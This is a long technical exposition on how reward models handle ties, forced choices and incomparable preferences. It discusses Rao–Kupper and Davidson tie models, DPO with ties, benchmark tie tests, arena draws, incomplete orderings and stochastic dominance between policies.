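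The same ambiguity affects Lemma 4. A thousand raters who each have one fixed weight, with the weights spread out as in the example, would produce the same pooled percentages as one rater who draws a fresh weight each time. Asking the same people twice would separate the two cases. Raters with fixed weights would never change their answers, while a rater with fresh weights would repeat the same choice between A and C only about 73% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Initially strong preferences held in 74% of cases and slight ones in 59%. Shifting trade-offs could explain the changed answers, but so could inattention, and the group was very small.

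### How much a forced choice is still worth

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" because it relies on forced choices that ignore incomparability. In their model, a system that treats a person's trade-offs as mistakes, and is certain of the person's utilities, never defers to that person.

Forced choices provide information that is lost when pairs are discarded. When the rater picks A over C, the engineer learns that the weight on helpfulness was above 0.4 at that moment. From the criterion scores and the choice rates of 84% for A over C and 98% for A over D, the engineer can calculate that the weight has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit with real raters in the HelpSteer2 data. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.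 With a tie button, many of those preferences might have gone unrecorded.

But the information about trade-offs lies in the percentages, and cleaning the data can destroy them. Suppose three raters each have an independent 84% chance of picking A over C, and each calls the difference slight. All three pick A about 60% of the time. Nearly all the other comparisons are split decisions, so their average rounds to zero and the HelpSteer rules drop them. A wins more than 99% of the comparisons that remain. The cleaned data would make A's advantage over C look almost as certain as C's advantage over D.

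Saving time and money is a weaker argument for forcing a choice. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", and reported that an average query took three to five seconds. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Asking people to explain their trade-offs would take far longer, but adding the two buttons need not slow them down much. The HelpSteer team had a more serious worry, that people will use such buttons to avoid thinking.

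A better reason is that averages over many people are stable. With 1,000 independent labels, the share picking A over C would usually fall within about two percentage points of 84%, however erratic each rater seemed. A company that only wants to know which answer most people would pick could reasonably use that figure, but it would not show whether any of those people thought A was better. Stable averages also don't always produce a ranking. Si gives the classic example of three equal groups ranking three options. The first group ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two thirds of people then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x.

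Calling forced choices "flawed from the start" is fair when they are used to record what people value, but too strong when they are used to predict what people will pick. An 84% majority may come from a mild preference, a difficult comparison, a divided crowd or two incomparable answers, and the reward model receives the same labels in each case. But the predictions for A, C and D were off by only about two points, and Nielsen and Rigotti's results on simple gambles also support using forced choices for prediction.

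Lemma 4 may even overstate what forced choices can reveal, because it assumes the person has an intended weight, t, which the average of many choices can recover. The rater in the example has accepted no exchange rate between helpfulness and caution. If there is no intended weight, the average may depend on incidental things such as the order of the answers on the screen, and collecting more labels would only measure those effects more precisely.

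## Reward models that allow ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so engineers who collect tie labels usually record half a win for each answer or discard the pair. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the model in 1967 to give ties their own probability, and Roger Davidson did so in a different way in 1970. Researchers have recently used both extensions to train language models. In both, a tie means that two answers are equal or too close to tell apart, and neither has an outcome for incomparable answers.

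### Two formulas for ties

Let d be the score gap rᵢ − rⱼ between answers i and j. The Rao–Kupper model is

P(i wins) = σ(d − log θ)

P(j wins) = σ(−d − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(i wins) − P(j wins).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Rao and Kupper thought some judges are not sensitive enough to detect small differences. In their model, a judge perceives the true gap plus some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, log θ. A larger θ means more ties. At θ = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

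Davidson started from a principle of Luce's, that the ratio of i's wins to j's wins should equal the ratio of their strengths, however many ties there are. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. With a gap of 1, the strengths have a ratio of about 2.7, but at θ = 3 the stronger answer wins 4.4 times as often as the weaker one. Davidson kept the rule by making the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With strength λ = eʳ, this gives

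P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ)).

Here ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Some papers, including *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), use ν for the factor written here as 2ν, so their values of ν are twice as large.

Two exactly equal answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) under Rao–Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson. Chen and colleagues set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that half of equal pairs tie. The two models then give different predictions as the gap grows:

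| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins | Davidson: better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 67% | 30% | 3% |

Some judges declare ties more readily than others, and a single tie parameter shared by all judges doesn't capture this difference. *EigenBench* (2025), in which language models judge one another against a written constitution, fits a separate tie parameter for each judge.

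### What happens when raters break ties at random

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when people see ties but have no tie button. They assume that the Rao–Kupper model is true and that a rater who sees a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The dataset then records i as the winner with probability

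q = P(i wins) + ½ P(tie).

With unlimited data, and a reward model flexible enough to fit each pair, the learned gap is whatever makes the Bradley–Terry formula produce q. Solving σ(learned gap) = q gives

learned gap = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e⁻ᵈ) / (1 + θ² + 2θe⁻ᵈ) ].

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. For θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, the better answer wins 47.5% of the time and ties 41.5% of the time, so q is about 68.3%. Bradley–Terry gives 68.3% at a gap of 0.77. With the same θ, very small gaps shrink by a quarter. Larger gaps shrink by more in absolute terms, but never by more than log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is about 0.51 for θ = 3.

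The shrinkage never reverses a ranking, so a system that generates several answers and sends the highest-scoring one would still send the same answer. The shrinkage matters more when engineers weigh the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the size of the gap between scores then affects the result.

The formula also assumes that the model can fit each gap separately. Suppose the scores of three answers are spaced one point apart. The formula gives learned gaps of 0.77 for each one-point gap and 1.61 for the two-point gap, but the two smaller gaps add up to only 1.54. No set of scores can produce all three learned gaps, so the result is an approximation when a prompt has more than two answers.

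How much harm comes from splitting ties, or from discarding them, depends on which tie model is true:

| What the engineer does with ties | True gap of 1 under Rao–Kupper (θ = 3) | True gap of 1 under Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Splits them evenly | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Discards them | 1.47 | 1.00 |

Under Davidson's model, discarding ties only loses data, because the ratio of wins to losses still matches Bradley–Terry exactly. Splitting ties when ν = 1 halves every gap, which preserves the gaps' relative sizes. Under Rao–Kupper, both treatments distort the gaps, in opposite directions. An engineer can check which model fits better only if raters could label ties.

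Liu and colleagues propose a correction for such datasets. During training, they estimate the bias in the current gap, subtract it and put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. On a very small language model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 53% to 60%. But the bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap in the loss, and the model can minimize the loss with a smaller gap of its own. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, the best-fitting gap would fall from 0.77 to about 0.58, so the improvement in accuracy probably has some other cause.

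### Training language models on tied pairs

Both teams tested tie models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. An answer's implied reward is

r = β log(probability under the model being trained / probability under the reference),

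plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so cancels out of any gap. The model raises an answer's reward by becoming more likely to write it than the reference is. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Ordinary DPO puts the gap between two implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the tie versions replace that loss with one from Rao–Kupper or Davidson. For a clear win, the new loss widens the gap. For a tie, it pushes the gap towards zero from either side.

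Liu and colleagues had no human dataset with tie labels, so they asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label the ties in a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553. The researchers then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs. The model that had not supplied the labels judged the results. The version trained with the Rao–Kupper loss beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties rose, and it won clearly more than half the time when every pair was a tie.

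This last result is weaker evidence for tie models than it seems. DPO normally starts training from the reference model, where every reward gap is zero and the tie loss is already at its minimum, so training the Rao–Kupper version only on ties should barely change it. Ordinary DPO is trained on human choices between answers that the labelling model rated equally good. The comparison probably shows that leaving a model alone is better than training it on arbitrary choices. That is useful to know, but it could also justify discarding the ties.

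The authors say the study's main limitation is its lack of human tie labels. Llama's and Qwen's tie counts for the dataset differed by a factor of four, so at least one of the models, and possibly both, applied the label very differently from people. The question "are the two responses equally good?" also leaves no way to report that they are incomparable.

Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test, on translating Chinese and French into English and on summarising online posts. For each sentence to translate, they sampled 32 translations from a language model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then labelled the pair with the smallest reward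 gap for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made the trained models worse at all three tasks. Adding them with either tie model did not raise the best performance above that reached with clear pairs alone, but the trained models performed about as well while staying closer to the reference model.

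The tie models were also much better at recognising ties. The table shows results on new Chinese–English pairs with β = 0.1, where the Rao–Kupper formula classifies each pair as a win or a tie.

| Training method | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
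| DPO with Rao–Kupper on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A reward gap of 13 points means near certainty that one answer is better, so the model trained only on clear pairs made extremely confident predictions about pairs with almost identical scores, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Davidson's version, with its own formula as the classifier, got 79.6% of clear pairs and 67.9% of tied pairs right. These results are good evidence against the common practice of filtering out close pairs, at least for anyone who wants to interpret the size of a reward gap.

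No person labelled these ties. Two translations with nearly the same BLEURT score may differ a lot, for instance if one is more accurate and the other more fluent. They would count as a tie in the experiment, even though a translator might call them incomparable.

### Ties that come from a limit of discernment

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) interprets the Rao–Kupper threshold as the difference below which a judge cannot distinguish two competitors. Without random error, the judge calls x better than y if x's utility exceeds y's by more than the threshold, and answers "cannot tell" if neither utility exceeds the other by that much. Luce studied orderings of this kind in 1956 and named them semiorders.

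In his example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the first has one cube and the last has five. The person cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, but easily distinguishes the first from the last. Equality is transitive and "cannot tell" is not, so a long run of "cannot tell" answers does not make the first and last cups equal.

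Rounding produces a different kind of tie. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of models that score research ideas, found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave two ideas the same rating in more than 40–60% of comparisons. The study's own reward models, which use continuous scores, tied in about 1% or fewer. Ties from rounding are transitive, but they depend on where the boundaries fall. For example, 6.6 ties with 7.4 but not with 6.4, even though 6.4 is closer.

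The small-improvement test, which checks whether a noticeable improvement to x makes it beat y, can also give a misleading result when a person cannot detect small differences in utility. Suppose a person notices only differences greater than 1. If x has a utility of 0 and y has 0.5, the person cannot tell them apart. An improvement then raises x to 1.2. The person notices the improvement, because 1.2 is more than 1 above 0, but still cannot tell the improved x from y, because they differ by only 0.7. The test correctly shows that x and y were not equal, but they were not incomparable either, because y was better by an amount too small to detect.

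Improving x twice avoids this problem. If the person notices each improvement, x has risen by more than two thresholds. Since it started at most one threshold below y, it must now be noticeably better than y. In the sleeping-pill example, one line of warning turns A, the full schedule, into A⁺ and raises its caution score from 0 to 1. A second line raises it to 2. The rater notices both improvements but still won't rank the result against B, the answer that is all warnings, and a limit of discernment cannot explain this refusal.

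### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most tests of reward models check only whether a model scores a good answer above a bad one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, that each have several correct answers. For instance, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand with some help from AI models.

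The Ties score combines two checks with fixed weights:

1. Does every correct answer score above every incorrect one?
2. Is the gap between correct and incorrect answers larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers?

A model that scores "red" at 5, "green" at 4.5 and "brown" at 2 passes both checks. If "green" scores 2.5 instead, the model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap between the two correct answers, "red" and "green", is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". The checks therefore allow the scores of correct answers to differ a little. This is sensible because models with continuous scores almost never give two answers exactly the same score.

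The 21 top models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025 scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. The model with the best overall benchmark score got only 81.2 on this part. The reward models that the team trained had published Ties scores from 31.1 to 88.3. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. Ties scores correlated less than scores on most other parts of the benchmark with how well a reward model picked answers on standard tasks, which mostly don't test how a model handles ties.

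Newer results are in the same range. *BiArbiter* (2026), published in November, reported a Ties score of 78.8 for its trained scoring model, down from 87.2 for the base model. The paper attributes the drop to a trade-off of sharpening the margins between answers. Training that widens the gap between the scores of good and bad answers can also spread out the scores of the good ones.

Ties scores from different papers are not always comparable. *VERA* (2026) tests judges that pick one answer without scoring the candidates, and warns that its Ties results do not measure the same thing as the published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset because it does not fit the paper's evaluation setting, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) leaves it out because Ties uses a different protocol. That paper also counts a judge as wrong whenever the correct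 answer ties for the highest score.

How a benchmark scores a reward model's own ties can change the model's rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026) ranked nine reward models for video, some of which often expressed no preference. Counting these ties as wrong put VisionReward seventh and PickScore second. Dropping them instead moved VisionReward up to second and PickScore down to fifth.

RewardBench 2 tests for equality with questions where any correct answer will do, so the correct answers are guaranteed to be equally good. A high score shows that a model does not invent strong preferences between equally correct answers such as "red" and "green", but it is little evidence of how the model would treat A and B, which differ in ways that matter to the rater.

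### What a draw means in a chatbot arena

Public sites such as Chatbot Arena collect tie votes from people on a large scale. When updating ratings after each comparison, Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each chatbot, which moves their ratings closer together. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks models both with this half-win rule and with Davidson's model.

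Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a draw is evidence that two chatbots are equally good. They used three sets of about 106,000, 30,000 and 24,000 battles, of which 30–40% were draws. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two chatbots' predicted chances of winning were close enough.

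Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, with the largest gain for Elo. Removing the same number of battles at random had almost no effect, so the benefit did not come from using less data.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between two chatbots' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. Draws were less likely than usual only in the tenth of battles with the largest differences, where they were 4–11% less likely.

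The weak link with ratings is not strong evidence against tie models. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, ties are only about 8% rarer at a gap of 1 (about 174 Elo points) than at a gap of 0. The results on easy questions are more persuasive. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a draw on that question shows only that the two answers were equally good.

This matters for anyone who cites the study to justify discarding ties from reward-model training. An arena rates whole chatbots, while a reward model scores individual answers. If two answers to an easy question are equally good, a reward model should learn to give them equal scores.

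Users in an arena may also declare a draw when they find two answers incomparable, since they have no other way to report this. If this happened often, we would expect more draws on subjective questions, where people's values are more likely to conflict. Tang and colleagues instead found that draws were less likely on the most subjective questions. But this doesn't show that incomparable answers are rare, because users may pick a winner even when they are torn, as raters do when an interface forces them to choose.

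### Why a tie label cannot stand in for "incomparable"

Suppose an engineer adds a tie button, and the rater uses it for every pair they cannot rank. Among the original four answers, the rater marks C, the general outline, as better than D, the vaguer one, and marks the other five pairs as ties. As the first section showed, no single set of scores can represent all these judgements, but a tie loss trains the model to fit them anyway. A's ties with C and D pull the scores of C and D toward A's score, and so toward each other, although the rater is certain that C is better.

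With Davidson's model at ν = 1 and equal weight on all six pairs, the best-fitting scores put C about 2.1 points above D, with A and B halfway between them. The model predicts that the rater will choose C over D only 55% of the time and call them tied 38% of the time. For A and C, it predicts a tie 47% of the time and a preference for C 40% of the time, though the rater never prefers C to A.

Fitting the tie parameter ν during training helps with these four answers. If ν and the score gaps grow together, the predictions can come arbitrarily close to the rater's labels. The model then behaves like the threshold rule, which can classify all six pairs correctly but fails once the chatbot drafts a fifth answer that scores 5 on both criteria, for the reason given in the first section.

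Labelling incomparable responses as tied also causes errors when one of them is slightly improved. If training gives A and B the same score, and scores A⁺ higher than A for its extra line of warning, then A⁺ also scores higher than B by the same amount. A chatbot choosing between B and A⁺ would send A⁺, the full schedule with its one line of warning, although the rater never judged it better than B. Choosing A⁺ over A′, a rewording of A, would be correct because A and A′ really are equal.

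A tie button is therefore useful for pairs like A and A′, but raters need a separate button for pairs like A and B. The loss must also not push the rewards of A and B closer together when a rater presses that separate button. A model with all four answers can meet this requirement and include Davidson's model as a special case.

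## Storing an incomplete ordering directly

When raters can answer "equal" and "incomparable" separately, the simplest alternative to turning their answers into scores is to store the ordering itself as a directed graph. Outcomes that a rater calls equal share a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the outcomes at the first node are better.

### What the graph contains

Take the sleeping-pill answers from the earlier sections, and add a fifth draft, E, that scores 5 on both criteria.

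| Node | Helpfulness | Caution | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its rewording A′ | 10 | 0 | none |
| A⁺ (A with one line of warning) | 10 | 1 | A and A′ |
| B | 0 | 10 | none |
| E | 5 | 5 | C |
| C | 4 | 4 | D |
| D | 3 | 3 | none |

Three arrows and one shared node determine how all 21 pairs of the seven answers compare. To compare two answers, a program looks for a path of arrows from one to the other. E beats D even though no arrow connects them directly, because E beats C and C beats D. Two answers at the same node are equal, and two answers with no path in either direction are incomparable. This gives five strict rankings, one tie and fifteen incomparable pairs.

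Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, use a graph of this kind for trajectories. They note that it needs at most w arrows per outcome, where w is the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes and w = 5, the graph needs at most 5,000 arrows, while there are 499,500 pairs of outcomes.

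Reading a missing path as "incomparable" is only safe if the rater has considered every pair. In *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2001), a system has an incomplete ordering when it stops interviewing a user early. The user may have a complete ranking that the system has not fully learned. The system should ask about gaps of this kind, but asking again wastes time if the rater has already answered "incomparable".

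The engineer can keep the two cases apart by storing each "incomparable" answer as a second type of link. These links also spare the rater some questions. Suppose the rater has found A incomparable to both E and D but hasn't been asked about A and C. If A were at least as good as C, A would beat D, because C beats D. If C were at least as good as A, E would beat A, because E beats C. Both results contradict the rater's answers, so A and C must be incomparable too. Only the pairs that neither type of link settles remain unknown.

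### Aumann's one-way utility

A graph can be awkward to use, and Aumann's 1962 theory offers a way to get a single number for each outcome without assuming completeness. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls a function u an "Aumann utility" if it meets two conditions:

- If x is better than y, then u(x) > u(y).
- If x and y are equal, then u(x) = u(y).

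Neither condition holds in reverse. If u(x) > u(y), x may be better than y or incomparable to it. If u(x) = u(y), the two may be equal or incomparable.

Such a function is attractive because choosing the highest-scoring outcome is always defensible, as Aumann also pointed out. If some available y were better than the chosen x, u(y) would be higher than u(x), so x would not have had the highest score. Adding helpfulness to caution gives one such function for the chatbot. A⁺ scores 11, while A, A′, B and E each score 10, C scores 8 and D scores 6. The chatbot would send A⁺, and the rater prefers no other answer to it.

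This partly justifies the common practice of discarding every incomparable pair before training. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs is a one-way utility if it ranks them all correctly and gives equal answers equal scores. If it is just as accurate on new answers, the rater will never prefer another answer on the list to the one the model scores highest.

But the function doesn't record which of its rankings came from the rater. A⁺ leads both A and B by one point, but only its lead over A reflects a preference. Evren objects that such a function extends the ordering without characterising it, so nobody can use it to work out where the person is undecided or what else they might have chosen. A different one-way utility that weights caution more heavily would send B. If a person has made no comparisons among ten outcomes, all 3,628,800 strict rankings are compatible with their preferences.

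One-way utilities can hide failures of transitivity. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, studied a version for gambles in which preferences must contain no cycles but need not be transitive. Someone might prefer x to y and y to z but have no preference between x and z. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for x, y and z respect both preferences but also put x above z.

### Predicting an ordering by abstaining

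A stored graph covers only the outcomes that someone has compared. To produce an incomplete ordering of new outcomes, a model has to predict which pairs to leave unranked. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, proposed a method that works with almost any ranking algorithm:

1. Resample the training data several times and train one ranker on each sample.
2. For each pair of new items, compute the share of rankers that put a ahead of b.
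3. Keep the rankings whose share reaches a threshold, add whatever follows by transitivity, and leave the other pairs unranked.

If the threshold is too low, majorities among the rankers can form a cycle, as in the earlier example of three equal groups that rank x, y and z differently. The method uses the lowest threshold that leaves no cycles, which keeps as many rankings as possible.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets in which the task was to rank positive examples above negative ones. They scored correctness from −1 (every ranked pair wrong) to 1 (every ranked pair right), and completeness as the share of relevant pairs that the model ranked. Correctness never fell when the model could abstain, and it usually rose. The largest gain was on a dataset of sonar readings, from 0.575 to 0.684, but the model ranked only 57.5% of the pairs. On German credit records, correctness rose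 from 0.568 to 0.610, with 74% of pairs ranked. Raising the threshold further increased correctness and reduced completeness.

Later work replaced the collection of rankers with a single probability model. In *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) predict a probability distribution over whole rankings, use it to calculate the probability that one item precedes another, and leave the pair unordered when that probability is too close to one half. They proved that, for two standard families of distributions, Mallows and Plackett–Luce, the result is always a proper incomplete ordering without cycles.

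The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings and gives each pair the same probability as Bradley–Terry. Requiring a 73% chance before ranking a pair is therefore the same as requiring a score gap of about 1. This is the threshold rule from the first section, which fails once E is added to A, C and D. Adding abstention to an ordinary reward model limits the orderings it can express in the same way, however much data the model has.

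### Why abstention mixes uncertainty with incomparability

A near-even prediction can mean that the model was trained on too little data, that the two outcomes are equal, or that people are torn between them. More labels would help only in the first case.

The opposite error is also common: a model can confidently rank a pair that the rater cannot compare. The rater in the earlier example was forced to choose, and the weights they put on helpfulness and caution varied slightly from one choice to the next. Suppose a model has learned this rater's choice rates for each pair perfectly and abstains whenever neither answer wins at least 75% of the time.

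| Pair | Rater's own judgement | Forced choices for the first answer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | C is better | always | C above D |
| A and D | incomparable | 98% | A above D |
| A and C | incomparable | 84% | A above C |
| A⁺ and B | incomparable | 60% | abstains |
| A and B | incomparable | 50% | abstains |
| A and A′ | equal | 50% | abstains |

The model produces two false rankings and labels a tie as incomparable. Raising the threshold to 90% would remove the ranking of A over C but not the ranking of A over D. No threshold could distinguish the pair A and B from the pair A and A′, because both pairs have the same choice rates.

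With the 2010 method, extra data makes the problem worse. If 1,000 labels favour A over C by 84% to 16%, almost every resample will too. The rankers will then all rank A above C, even though the rater never did, because disagreement between rankers measures how much the result depends on the sample, not whether the rater had a preference.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes a complete ranking usually exists and treats an unranked pair as one on which the model abstained. Their correctness measure does not penalise a model for ranking a pair that has no true order. They concluded that predicting real incomparability would need different learning algorithms and measures. Abstention is still useful for deciding which pairs to send to a human, if the human can label a pair "incomparable".

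### Comparing policies

So far each comparison has been between two definite outcomes, but a trained system usually produces outcomes with some probability. A chatbot samples its answers, and a robot can't fully predict the effects of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the system's rule for acting. Each policy leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and training is a search for a better policy. Even a complete ordering of outcomes doesn't immediately determine which of two policies is better.

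Drago and colleagues show this with an example of three trajectories. Answers E, C and D, which the rater ranks in that order, can stand in for them. The first policy sends E half the time and C half the time. The second sends E 80% of the time and D 20%. Two sets of utilities agree with the rater's order:

| Policy | E | C | D | Average utility if E = 4, C = 2, D = 0 | Average utility if E = 4, C = 2, D = −2 |
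|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The second policy is better under the first set of utilities and worse under the second. (The paper prints the ranking of its trajectories in reverse, but its utilities make the first trajectory best.) The rater has said that C is better than D but not by how much, and the comparison between the policies depends on the size of that difference.

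Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy dominates another only if it has the higher average utility under every utility function compatible with the ordering. Aumann's approach uses only one such function.

For a complete ordering, we can easily test for dominance without checking infinitely many functions one at a time. We list the outcomes from best to worst and add up each policy's probabilities going down the list. One policy weakly dominates another exactly when its running total is at least as high at every step. The dominance is strict if its total is also higher at some step.

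| Policy | E | E or C | E, C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The second policy is ahead at the first step and behind at the next, so neither dominates.

The test works because the difference between two average utilities depends only on the running totals and the gaps between neighbouring outcomes. Here, with u for utility, the first policy's lead is

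(u(E) − u(C)) × (0.5 − 0.8) + (u(C) − u(D)) × (1 − 0.8).

Both utility gaps are positive, but nothing else about them is known. If every difference in running totals is zero or positive, the lead can't be negative. If one difference is negative, a utility function with a large enough gap at that point makes the lead negative. In the example, the lead is −0.2 when both gaps are 2, and +0.2 when the gap between C and D is 4.

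Economists have long used the same test under the name first-order stochastic dominance. According to the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), it is popular because people who rank the outcomes in the same order all prefer the dominant gamble, even if their utilities differ.

Such agreement is rare when there are many outcomes. *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (Fried, 2019) proves that if two probability distributions over m fully ranked outcomes are drawn uniformly at random, one dominates the other with probability 2/m. That is one in five for ten outcomes and one in fifty for 100. Policies from the same training run are not random draws, and one may be a small improvement on the other, so they might be comparable more often. But Fried's result is for complete orderings, and removing rankings can only make dominance rarer.

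### Testing dominance when the ordering is incomplete

When some outcomes are incomparable, the rater's rankings don't give a single ordered list for the running-total test. Drago and colleagues prove that one policy weakly dominates another exactly when it passes the test for every linear extension, meaning every complete ranking that keeps all the rater's strict rankings.

With only A, C and D, where C beats D and A is incomparable to both, there are three linear extensions, because A can go first, in the middle or last. Suppose one policy always sends C and another sends A or D with equal probability. The first policy passes the test if A goes last, but fails at the first step if A goes first, because it never sends A and the other policy does so half the time. It therefore does not dominate, since dominance requires passing all three tests. A policy that sends A or C with equal probability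 does pass all three against the one that sends A or D.

When many outcomes are incomparable, the number of linear extensions becomes very large, up to the factorial of the number of outcomes. Drago and colleagues had no efficient way to avoid this and conjectured that the problem is computationally hard.

If problem size is measured by the number of outcomes, the conjecture is wrong, because Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin (2017) had already published an efficient test in *Detecting stochastic dominance for poset-valued random variables*. Their test uses upper sets. An upper set is a set of outcomes that contains every outcome better than any of its members. For any k, the top k outcomes of a linear extension form an upper set, and every upper set arises this way. So passing every running-total test is the same as having at least as much probability on every upper set.

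There can be a huge number of upper sets too, but a program only needs to find the worst one. Let p and q be the probabilities that two policies give to each outcome. To test whether the first policy weakly dominates the second, give each outcome i a variable mᵢ between 0 and 1, and

maximise Σ mᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), with m for the better outcome at least as large as m for the worse one along every arrow.

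The first policy weakly dominates the second exactly when the maximum is zero. Finding the maximum is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently, whose constraints come from the stored graph. When the first policy always sends C and the second sends A or D, setting m to 1 for A and 0 for the others gives 0.5, so the first policy does not weakly dominate the second.

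Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. One policy weakly dominates another if moving probability from better outcomes to worse ones can turn the first policy into the second. For example, moving the 50% on C down to D turns "A or C" into "A or D". Turning "always C" into "A or D" would require moving some probability from C to A, which isn't allowed because C is not ranked above A. Checking whether such moves exist is a network-flow problem, which known algorithms solve in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of outcomes.

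The test is still impractical for most trained systems because they have too many possible outcomes. A robot with 20 possible combinations of situation and action at each step can have up to 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) trajectories after ten steps. A chatbot has far more possible answers. An engineer could apply the test to a few hundred sampled answers, but raters would have to compare those answers first, and the result would hold only for the sample.

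### What the ordering offers a training algorithm

Storing the ordering directly assumes less than any other approach. It assumes that preferences are transitive, but doesn't require a hidden reward, a formula for how people choose or a fixed number of criteria. It is a good format for the raw data because an engineer can always derive scores from the ordering later, but not the reverse.

A directly stored ordering is a poor format for a system that must handle new answers. A new answer has no arrows, and the graph doesn't record what made earlier answers good, so someone has to compare the new answer with the old ones. If the rater has fully ranked 1,000 old answers, about ten comparisons are enough, because each one halves the range of possible positions. If the old answers are all incomparable to one another, the new one may need 1,000 comparisons. Drago and colleagues take the ordering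 as given and leave open how to learn it from a sample of comparisons.

Training also needs a reward for each sampled answer, which an ordering does not provide. An ordering does identify some improvements. For example, moving probability from D to C improves the chatbot under every compatible utility. But once the chatbot has stopped sending D, no further change among the original four answers counts as an improvement. A chatbot that always sends A, one that always sends B and one that picks at random from A, B and C are all optimal by this standard.

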